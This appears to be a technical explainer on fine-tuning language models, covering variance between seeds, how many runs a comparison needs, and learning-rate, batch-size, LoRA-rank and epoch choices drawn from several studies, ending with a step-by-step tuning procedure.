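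In one study, researchers fine-tuned OLMo-7B and T5-11B with LoRA, using three seeds for each dataset. Bias scores varied slightly more across seeds than MMLU scores did. For some biases, one seed gave a score near zero and another gave a much higher one, so a researcher who did only one run could report a bias that doesn't appear in the next.

Averaging over the seeds recovered part of the pattern, with the averages correlating at 0.49 and 0.59 with the bias scores of the original, fully fine-tuned models. Itzhak and colleagues call these correlations strong, but they account for only about a quarter to a third of the variation. Some of the mismatch may come from using LoRA and a smaller dataset.

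The researchers then swapped the two instruction datasets. The resulting models resembled others with the same base model more than others with the same instruction data. Grouping the models by base model scored 0.104 on a standard measure of how well groups separate, where 1 is perfect, while grouping them by dataset scored 0.028. Both scores are low, but the difference suggests that the base model is the main source of the biases.

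### What a single run can support

Many published comparisons use one run per recipe. Steven Bethard's 2022 survey of 85 language-processing papers, cited by Bui and colleagues, found potentially risky uses of random seeds in more than half and a single fixed seed in 24.

Whether this matters depends on how large the difference is relative to σ. The table shows the sample sizes the formula gives for three standard deviations like those above.

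| Standard deviation | Runs to detect 1 point | Runs to detect 3.2 points | Runs to detect 6.3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.3 | 36 | 4 | 1 |
| 4.4 | 407 | 40 | 11 |

The smallest numbers are optimistic because they assume the researcher already knows σ, which can't be measured from one run. A six-point gain on a stable set-up is believable from single runs, but a one-point gain usually isn't unless it recurs across several models or datasets.

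Trying many recipes makes the problem worse. If a team tests five equally good recipes once each and reports the best score, that score is on average 1.16σ too high. This is 0.7 points when σ = 0.6 and 5.1 points when σ = 4.4. A developer can reasonably release the best of several runs, as the *Tulu 3* team did, but the best run's score overstates what the recipe typically produces. The 70-billion-parameter model's winning score of 72.6 is 1.1 points above the average for its recipe.

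Single runs also can't establish that a method has no effect. Kirouane and Petrocheilos scored 69.5 with examples selected for the structure of their reasoning and 69.0 with a random sample of the same size, and concluded that selection does nothing. If σ is 4.4 for these recipes too, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 6.2 points, so their result would be consistent with a true effect of about 12 points in either direction. Selection studies that drew several random samples provide better evidence. The same caution applies to safety scores, which Fraser and colleagues found could vary by nine points between seeds.

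### Ways to get a more reliable answer

The most useful step is to repeat the baseline before testing any changes. *Project Greenhouse* used the spread of its four baseline runs to judge which later differences were worth interpreting. A new method that beats the baseline needs repeats too, since its spread may be larger. For small models, this takes little compute. The subliminal-learning study went through about 1,094 rounds of data generation, training and testing in 518 GPU-hours, or roughly half a GPU-hour each. It also states what the seed controlled and gives 95 per cent intervals over five seeds. With three seeds, such an interval extends about 2.5 standard deviations either side of the average. For the Greek recipe, that gives 73.8 ± 10.9, which makes the imprecision of the result clear.

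Paired tests reduce sampling error by comparing two models question by question. In the BoolQ example, only the 52 questions on which the runs disagree affect the comparison. The standard error of the difference is √52/1,000, or 0.7 points, compared with 1.6 if each run had answered a separate set of 1,000 questions. But a paired test treats the two models as fixed, so it would probably show a highly significant difference between Greek seeds 42 and 43, even though they came from the same recipe. To compare recipes, researchers need paired questions and several runs of each recipe.

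Another option is to average the weights of several runs into one model, often called a model soup. The results are modest:

- In *Tulu 3*, the best soups scored 60.2 and 72.5, while the best single runs scored 60.1 and 72.6.
- *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026), which tested a small classifier, found that averaging two seeds gained 0.4 points over the average single run, with an interval from −0.2 to +0.9.
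- *Project Greenhouse* found that its averaged model matched the best run on one set of search tests and beat all four on another, but by amounts close to the noise.
- *Trajectory Soup* (2026) averaged models from separate runs of an earlier training stage, before SFT. After SFT, its two versions scored 61.39 and 61.52, while the three separate branches scored between 60.67 and 61.11.

Averaging the weights of several runs seems to give a result close to that of the best run, even if it rarely beats it, and nobody has to identify which run was best. Averaging should work less well if one run has failed, because the average could land in the region of high loss that Mosbach and colleagues found between failed and successful BERT models. With LoRA, the developer has to average the products BA, because averaging the A and B matrices separately gives a different model.

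Some measures are less sensitive to chance. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained 20 one-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying the starting weights in ten and the data order in the other ten. Benchmarks that varied more between these runs also tended to vary more between the last few checkpoints of a single run. Comparing late checkpoints can therefore identify noisy benchmarks without repeated training runs, and averaging scores over them made small experiments better at predicting the results of large ones. However, late checkpoints can't show whether another seed would have failed, and the study didn't cover fine-tuning.

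Heineman and colleagues also recommend measures based on probabilities instead of accuracy. If a model is choosing between "Canberra" and "Sydney" and its probability for "Canberra" rises from 0.49 to 0.51, its answer changes from wrong to right, but the log probability rises by only 0.04. The smoother measure is therefore less sensitive to small random differences between training runs. It is useful only if it tracks the behaviour that matters, which validation loss did not do for LIMA.

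## Which training settings keep fine-tuning stable?

For a narrow task with a few thousand examples, the best evidence supports training for one or two epochs with a learning rate that peaks at about 0.001 for LoRA or 0.00003 for full fine-tuning, then falls during the run. Broader datasets and other models can need different values. Poor settings can make the loss climb until the model's output is useless (divergence), make the model memorise its training responses (overfitting), or damage its earlier abilities (forgetting).

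### The learning rate

A learning rate that is too high makes each update overshoot. Suppose one weight is a distance w from its best value and the loss is ½hw², where h is the curvature, or sharpness, of the loss. The slope is hw, so one step of plain gradient descent at learning rate η leaves a distance of (1 − ηh)w. With h = 100 and a rate of 0.015, that factor is −0.5, so the distance halves at every step. With a rate of 0.03 it is −2, so the distance doubles. The distance shrinks only if the rate is below 2/h, which is 0.02 here. A developer can't calculate the limit this way for a language model, which has billions of weights and an optimizer that rescales the slopes. But real runs also go from stable to unstable over a small range of rates.

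In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) mapped that range in detail. They work for Baseten, a company that sells model training, and used four datasets from its customers, on security, leasing, customer support and documentation. They planned 1,008 runs on nine Qwen3 and Llama 3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Each run trained on 5,000 examples for one epoch. The researchers fixed the seeds so that only the settings changed, so the results don't show how much outcomes vary between seeds.

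The best learning rate for LoRA stayed near 0.001 at every model size, and the best rate for full fine-tuning was about 0.00003. About a quarter of the 144 LoRA runs at 0.003 (38 runs, including all 16 with Llama-3.1-8B) ended with a validation loss no better than before training. No run at any other setting failed this way. Another 24 runs, also all at 0.003, ended well above their own lowest loss. Because the best LoRA rate was only a third of one that often ruined the model, a developer who is unsure should try a lower rate before a higher one. Using 0.001 for every LoRA run raised the loss by less than 0.01 nats compared with tuning the rate for each case.

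The same learning rates also worked on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model that the researchers had left out of their calculations. LoRA did best at a learning rate of 0.001 in 13 of 16 combinations of dataset and batch size.

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) puts the best learning rate for LoRA at about 10 times the best rate for full fine-tuning, based on 14 Llama and Qwen models trained on Tülu 3. For runs of less than about 100 steps, it suggests 15 times. O'Neill and colleagues found a ratio of about 33, but the two results may not conflict, because they tried only rates roughly three times apart. If the true best rates were 0.0006 for LoRA and 0.00005 for full fine-tuning, a ratio of 12, their grid would still have pointed to 0.001 and 0.00003.

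The settings in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2025) are much harder to reconcile with the settings above. The researchers trained 1,070 models from 12 base models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, mostly on 1,000 examples each. Their LoRA learning rate was 0.000002, 500 times lower than Baseten's and even lower than their own rate for full fine-tuning.

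The way Harada and colleagues chose their learning rate probably explains the difference. They tried rates up to 0.0001 on one model and compared the results on MMLU and MT-Bench, where an LLM judge grades two-turn conversations. MMLU mainly tests knowledge from before fine-tuning, so a model that fine-tuning barely changes can still score well. The usual optimizer moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step. Ten epochs on 1,000 examples at a batch size of 128 take about 80 steps, enough to move an adapter weight by 0.00016 at the rate they chose. One epoch on 5,000 examples at a batch size of 16 and a rate of 0.001 can move it by 0.31. Both figures ignore the decrease in learning rate during training. Their comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning may therefore be between a barely trained adapter and a properly trained model.

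In *Unveiling the Secret Recipe*, Pareja, Nayak and colleagues (2024) fully fine-tuned models of 3 to 7 billion parameters on about 825,000 examples of instructions, knowledge and skills, with one random seed. Raising the learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.0001 left the MMLU score of IBM's Granite 7B at 52 per cent, but its MT-Bench score fell from 6.76 to 6.47 out of 10 and its GSM8K score fell from 38 to 30 per cent.

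| Source | Method | Rate | Batch size | Examples | Basis for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Neill and colleagues | LoRA | 0.001 | 8 to 64 | 5,000, one task | Validation loss |
| O'Neill and colleagues | Full | 0.00003 | 16 or 64 | 5,000, one task | Validation loss |
| Harada and colleagues | LoRA | 0.000002 | 128 | 1,000 | MMLU and MT-Bench |
| Harada and colleagues | Full | 0.00001 | 32 | 1,000 | MMLU and MT-Bench |
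| Pareja and colleagues | Full, Granite | 0.00002 | 3,840 or 7,680 | 825,000, broad | General benchmarks |

The three learning rates for full fine-tuning are close, even though the data differed. The model can matter more than the data. Pareja and colleagues found that Mistral 7B did best at 0.000001, a twentieth of the rate for Granite.

### Schedules that fall and schedules that don't

A cosine schedule starts at the peak learning rate and lowers the rate along a smooth curve, usually to near zero. The average rate is about half the peak, so a constant schedule at the same peak moves the weights farther in total and still takes large steps at the end. O'Neill and colleagues compared the two schedules on Qwen3-8B with LoRA, using two datasets and three batch sizes at each learning rate.

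| Peak rate | Average result over six comparisons |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | Constant better by 0.0175 nats |
| 0.0003 | Constant better by 0.0019 nats, with mixed results |
| 0.001 | Cosine better by 0.0448 nats |
| 0.003 | Constant worse by 2.03 nats at the end of the run |

At a learning rate of 0.0001, the constant schedule's larger total movement helped because the rate was too low. At 0.003, the constant runs ended with losses 1.7 to 5.0 nats above those of their own best checkpoints. Some had looked competitive halfway through, so an early check would not have caught the failure. A loss 2.03 nats higher than with the cosine schedule means the model's typical probability for the correct token was about an eighth as large.

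Pareja and colleagues recommend a constant learning rate because it is simpler than a cosine schedule. Granite's best MMLU scores were 52.4 with a constant rate and 52.5 with cosine, while its MT-Bench scores were slightly higher with the constant rate. These small differences fit the Baseten results, since the learning rate was low for full fine-tuning. However, the cosine run reached its best scores with only about half as many examples. They also found no benefit from warm-up, which raises the rate gradually over the first steps.

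### Batch size

Advice on batch size differs because researchers hold different things constant. In the Baseten experiments, every run made one pass through 5,000 examples, which takes 625 updates at a batch size of 8 and 79 at a batch size of 64. Runs with smaller batches reached a lower loss in about the same time. With the batch size of 3,840 that Pareja and colleagues recommend, a run would have only two updates.

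With 825,000 examples and many epochs, large batches worked well. These are the Granite 7B results when all the data was in one mix.

| Batch size | Best MMLU score (%) | Examples processed by then | Updates by then | Best MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 51.6 | 2.1 million | 16,401 | 6.41 |
| 3,840 | 52.6 | 3.7 million | 962 | 6.77 |
| 7,680 | 52.9 | 8.9 million | 1,157 | 6.83 |

The paper describes the runs as having about the same number of updates, but that doesn't match these figures. The small-batch run took far more steps at the same learning rate as the other two, so it could drift farther from the base model. A lower rate might have narrowed the gap. The largest-batch run also needed more than four times as many examples as the smallest-batch run to gain 1.3 points on MMLU.

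On 10,000 OpenThoughts3 examples, Thinking Machines found that larger batches hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, and that raising the LoRA rank didn't help. Both methods reached their lowest loss with small batches. A developer who needs a larger batch than the GPU can hold can use gradient accumulation, provided the code averages the loss correctly.

### Adapter size

LoRA software multiplies the product BA by α/r, where r is the rank and α is a fixed number. This scaling makes the best learning rate nearly independent of the rank. A learning rate copied from another project may be wrong if that project used a different α.

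O'Neill and colleagues varied the adapter rank on two datasets and two models, with α = 32 and a learning rate of 0.001. Compared with rank 64, the loss was 0.006 to 0.010 nats higher at rank 8 and at most 0.003 nats higher at rank 32. Rank 128 lowered the loss in three of four cases, but by less than 0.001 nats. Differences this small could change with the seed. Rank 32 looks like a reasonable default, and its adapter is half the size of the one at rank 64.

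A large dataset can exceed what an adapter can hold. Thinking Machines gives a rough estimate of this limit, based on earlier work which found that a network can store about two bits per parameter. Typical training text has a loss of around one bit (0.69 nats) per token. A rank-256 adapter on all layers of Llama-3.1-8B has 0.70 billion parameters, so it could hold about 1.4 billion bits, or about 1.4 billion tokens. The largest Baseten dataset, with 15 million response tokens, is well within this limit, while the *Step 3.5 Flash* set, with 7.23 billion tokens, would exceed it about five times over. The estimate assumes that the model memorises every token, which isn't necessary to learn a task. In the experiments, adapters that were too small kept learning, but more slowly than full fine-tuning.

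LoRA's performance also depends on which layers it adapts. Some developers add it only to the attention matrices, which combine information from different tokens. Thinking Machines found that this worked worse than adapting the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and hold most of the weights. That was true even when the two adapters had almost the same number of parameters.

### How many epochs?

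O'Neill and colleagues trained separate runs of one, two, four and eight epochs on 5,000 examples. Validation loss reached its minimum by about two epochs in every case and then rose, by 40 to 120 per cent on the harder tasks. Yet the scores that an LLM judge gave for the customer's task held steady or improved up to eight epochs. (The paper's conclusion says that task quality does not improve after two epochs, which is stronger than its results for this experiment.)

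A model can get worse at predicting a reference answer without giving worse answers itself. Suppose the held-out response is "The capital is Canberra." and the model has become more likely to give the short answer "Canberra." If its probability for "The" as the first word falls from 0.20 to 0.02, the loss on that word rises from 1.6 to 3.9 nats, even though the model's own answer is still correct.

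Validation loss was more useful for choosing between learning rates and batch sizes. With the same model, dataset and training method, runs with lower loss tended to get higher task scores. The rank correlations ranged from −0.38 to −0.88, where −1 would mean that ordering runs from lowest to highest loss also ordered them from highest to lowest score. Loss did not work for comparing model families. Before fine-tuning, Llama models had lower loss than Qwen models of similar size on some tasks but also lower task scores. The judge isn't fully independent either, because Baseten had kept only training responses that passed the same evaluation.

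Early training loss is a poor substitute for validation loss. Pareja and colleagues found that runs with small gradients and higher training loss early on got better benchmark scores, and they suggest stopping other runs early to save money. But a lower learning rate also keeps early training loss higher, so these signs may mostly identify the runs with lower rates. They are less likely to help once a developer has settled on a rate.

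General instruction following provides the clearest evidence for stopping after two epochs. Qwen3-8B scored 78 per cent on IFEval before training. After full fine-tuning on the customer-support data, it scored 73 per cent at two epochs and 34 per cent at eight. However, scores fell with more epochs in only about half of the cases, and they changed little on the information-extraction tasks.

In Baseten's tests, new examples worked better than repeated ones. Two passes over 5,000 examples take as much training as one pass over 10,000, and in all 12 comparisons matched this way, the larger set gave a lower validation loss, by 16 per cent on average. Harada and colleagues found no consistent gain in accuracy from training on 20,000 examples instead of 1,000. However, they tested on general benchmarks, while Baseten tested on the task in the training data, so more examples may have improved performance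 on that task without improving anything else.

Long reasoning data seems to be an exception to the two-epoch limit. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) kept the number of updates fixed while replacing new examples with repeated ones. Olmo3-7B and Qwen3-8B did better on competition mathematics and hard science questions when trained on fewer examples for more epochs. One possible reason is that a model needs many passes to learn how to reason at length, but only a modest number of example solutions. The result matches one part of the Baseten study, where task scores didn't fall as the validation loss rose. Developers training a reasoning model should compare checkpoints by correct answers, and those training an assistant for several jobs should also test it on jobs that are not in the training data.

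### Loss of general ability

In the longest runs, training on one customer's task lowered the scores of Baseten's models on all three other customers' tasks, by 0.05 to 0.44 on scales from 0 to 1. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests in the same way.

LoRA's reputation for protecting a model's earlier abilities rests largely on *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, a 2024 study by Dan Biderman and colleagues. Newer evidence is mixed. In the Baseten runs, full fine-tuning matched or beat LoRA's validation loss in all 72 matched comparisons, but LoRA achieved a median of 98 per cent of full fine-tuning's improvement. With more epochs, both methods lost similar amounts of instruction-following ability. This makes sense if forgetting depends mostly on how much the model's behaviour changes. A LoRA run with a low learning rate or a small adapter may forget less simply because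 it has learned less.

In *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?*, Laskar, Fu and TN (2026) found a much bigger advantage for LoRA. They trained Qwen3-4B separately on three tool-call datasets and tested each model on held-out examples from its own dataset. The scores are percentages of exactly correct answers.

| Dataset | Before training | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| xLAM | 76.6 | 80.4 | 88.0 |
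| ToolACE | 28.1 | 22.8 | 30.4 |
| Glaive | 45.3 | 44.1 | 47.6 |

Full fine-tuning made the model worse at two of the three tasks it was trained on. The researchers suggest that full fine-tuning damages tool use, but poor settings could also explain the result. They made this comparison at only one model size. LoRA training can also lower scores on other datasets. The same model's xLAM score fell from 76.6 to 68.4 after LoRA training on Glaive, which has mostly conversations with few tool calls.

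Replay is a more direct remedy. The developer mixes examples of earlier tasks into the new data, so that an update that harms an old ability also raises the loss. If the original data isn't available, the developer can use a public instruction dataset or the original model's answers to general prompts. Laskar and colleagues ran the closest test in these experiments by training on a mix of the three tool-calling datasets instead of any single one. After LoRA training on the mix, Qwen3-4B scored 82.5, 30.5 and 46.3, above its starting score on all three. It scored 5.5 points lower on xLAM than the model trained only on xLAM. This shows that mixing can protect the tasks in the mix, but not that it protects others. Replay can also hurt the new task. In the Greek reasoning experiments, models given a second training phase with ordinary conversations added did worse than those trained only on reasoning.

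Two other findings suggest ways to change the model less. Harada and colleagues found that training data the base model could already predict well tended to produce larger gains, and that this predictability mattered more than the data's similarity to the test. O'Neill and colleagues replaced AdamW, the standard optimizer, with a newer one called Muon. Task scores were about the same, but IFEval scores were higher with Muon on all four datasets, by an average of 9 points. The comparison used only one checkpoint per method on each dataset, and Muon needed a learning rate about three times lower.

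### When longer pretraining makes a model easier to damage

A base model normally gets better the longer it is pretrained, that is, initially trained to predict the next token. But Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found that longer pretraining can make the fine-tuned model worse, which they call catastrophic overtraining. They fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a one-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute, on conversations released by Anthropic. They tuned the learning rate for each checkpoint and averaged three runs.

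Before fine-tuning, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. After fine-tuning, it scored up to 3 per cent lower on AlpacaEval and about 2 per cent lower on general tests, where it only matched a checkpoint trained on half as many tokens. OLMo-2-7B showed no such drop at up to 3 trillion tokens.

To find the cause, the researchers added random noise to the weights of small models. The same amount of noise did more harm to models with longer pretraining. They explain this with a simplified linear network, which learns the features of its data one at a time, starting with the strongest. If the newest feature has strength σ, the network has width d and the noise has standard deviation γ, learning that feature changes the noisy network's loss by at least

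(2dγ² − σ)σ

Suppose 2dγ² is 0.5. Learning a feature of strength 1.0 can lower the loss by as much as 0.5, but learning one of strength 0.4 raises it by at least 0.04. Late in training, only weak features remain to be learned, and each one increases the potential damage from noise by more than it improves accuracy. Fine-tuning small models produced the same pattern, although fine-tuning isn't random noise. A lower fine-tuning learning rate could delay the damage, but sometimes the model then learned the new task less well.

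The OLMo-1B checkpoints came from one run with a falling learning rate, so the later ones had a lower rate as well as more training tokens. The small-model experiments removed the difference in rate and still found the effect, but later work suggests that the falling rate contributes. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) measured sharpness in checkpoints of five language models and found that it increased during pretraining. Two of the models had schedules that hold the rate steady and then lower it, and the authors take the timing of the increase as evidence that the falling rate causes it. In the single-weight example, raising h from 100 to 150 lowers the learning-rate limit from 0.02 to 0.013, so fine-tuning at a rate of 0.015 would have worked before but would now diverge.

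*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) found that pretraining with an optimizer designed to find flatter solutions delayed the onset of overtraining in models with 60 million parameters. Raising the peak learning rate in pretraining also reduced forgetting when the models learned a new task, even beyond the rate that gave the best base model. Most developers who fine-tune a model had no say in its pretraining, but they can compare two base models after a short fine-tuning run instead of relying on their published scores. Evidence for overtraining in models large enough for most products is still limited.

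### Choosing settings on a limited budget

This procedure assumes a narrow task, a few thousand examples and a model with up to about 30 billion parameters.

1. Test the model before training. Record its validation loss, its task score, and its scores on instruction following and any other ability that matters.
2. Train two LoRA runs of one epoch, at rates of 0.0003 and 0.001. Put the adapter on all layers, with rank 32 and α = 32, and use a batch size of 16 and a cosine schedule. For full fine-tuning, try 0.00001 and 0.00003. If the data is broad or the model is unfamiliar, add a lower rate.
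3. Stop a run if its validation loss climbs well above its minimum during the first epoch, and cut the rate to a third.
4. Choose between the runs by validation loss, then check the winner's answers on the real task. To compare different base models, use task scores instead.
5. Train the winner again from the start for two epochs, so that the schedule ends at the right point. Keep the second epoch only if the gain on the task is worth any loss elsewhere. For long reasoning data, try more epochs.
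6. If the model has lost too much general ability, lower the rate or add general examples, and repeat all the tests. If it hasn't learned the task well enough, spend money on new examples before more epochs.
7. Repeat the final recipe with two more seeds.

This takes five runs if steps 3 and 6 require no corrections. If the budget covers only three, a developer could skip the lower learning rate and the second epoch, and use all three runs to test different seeds at 0.001.
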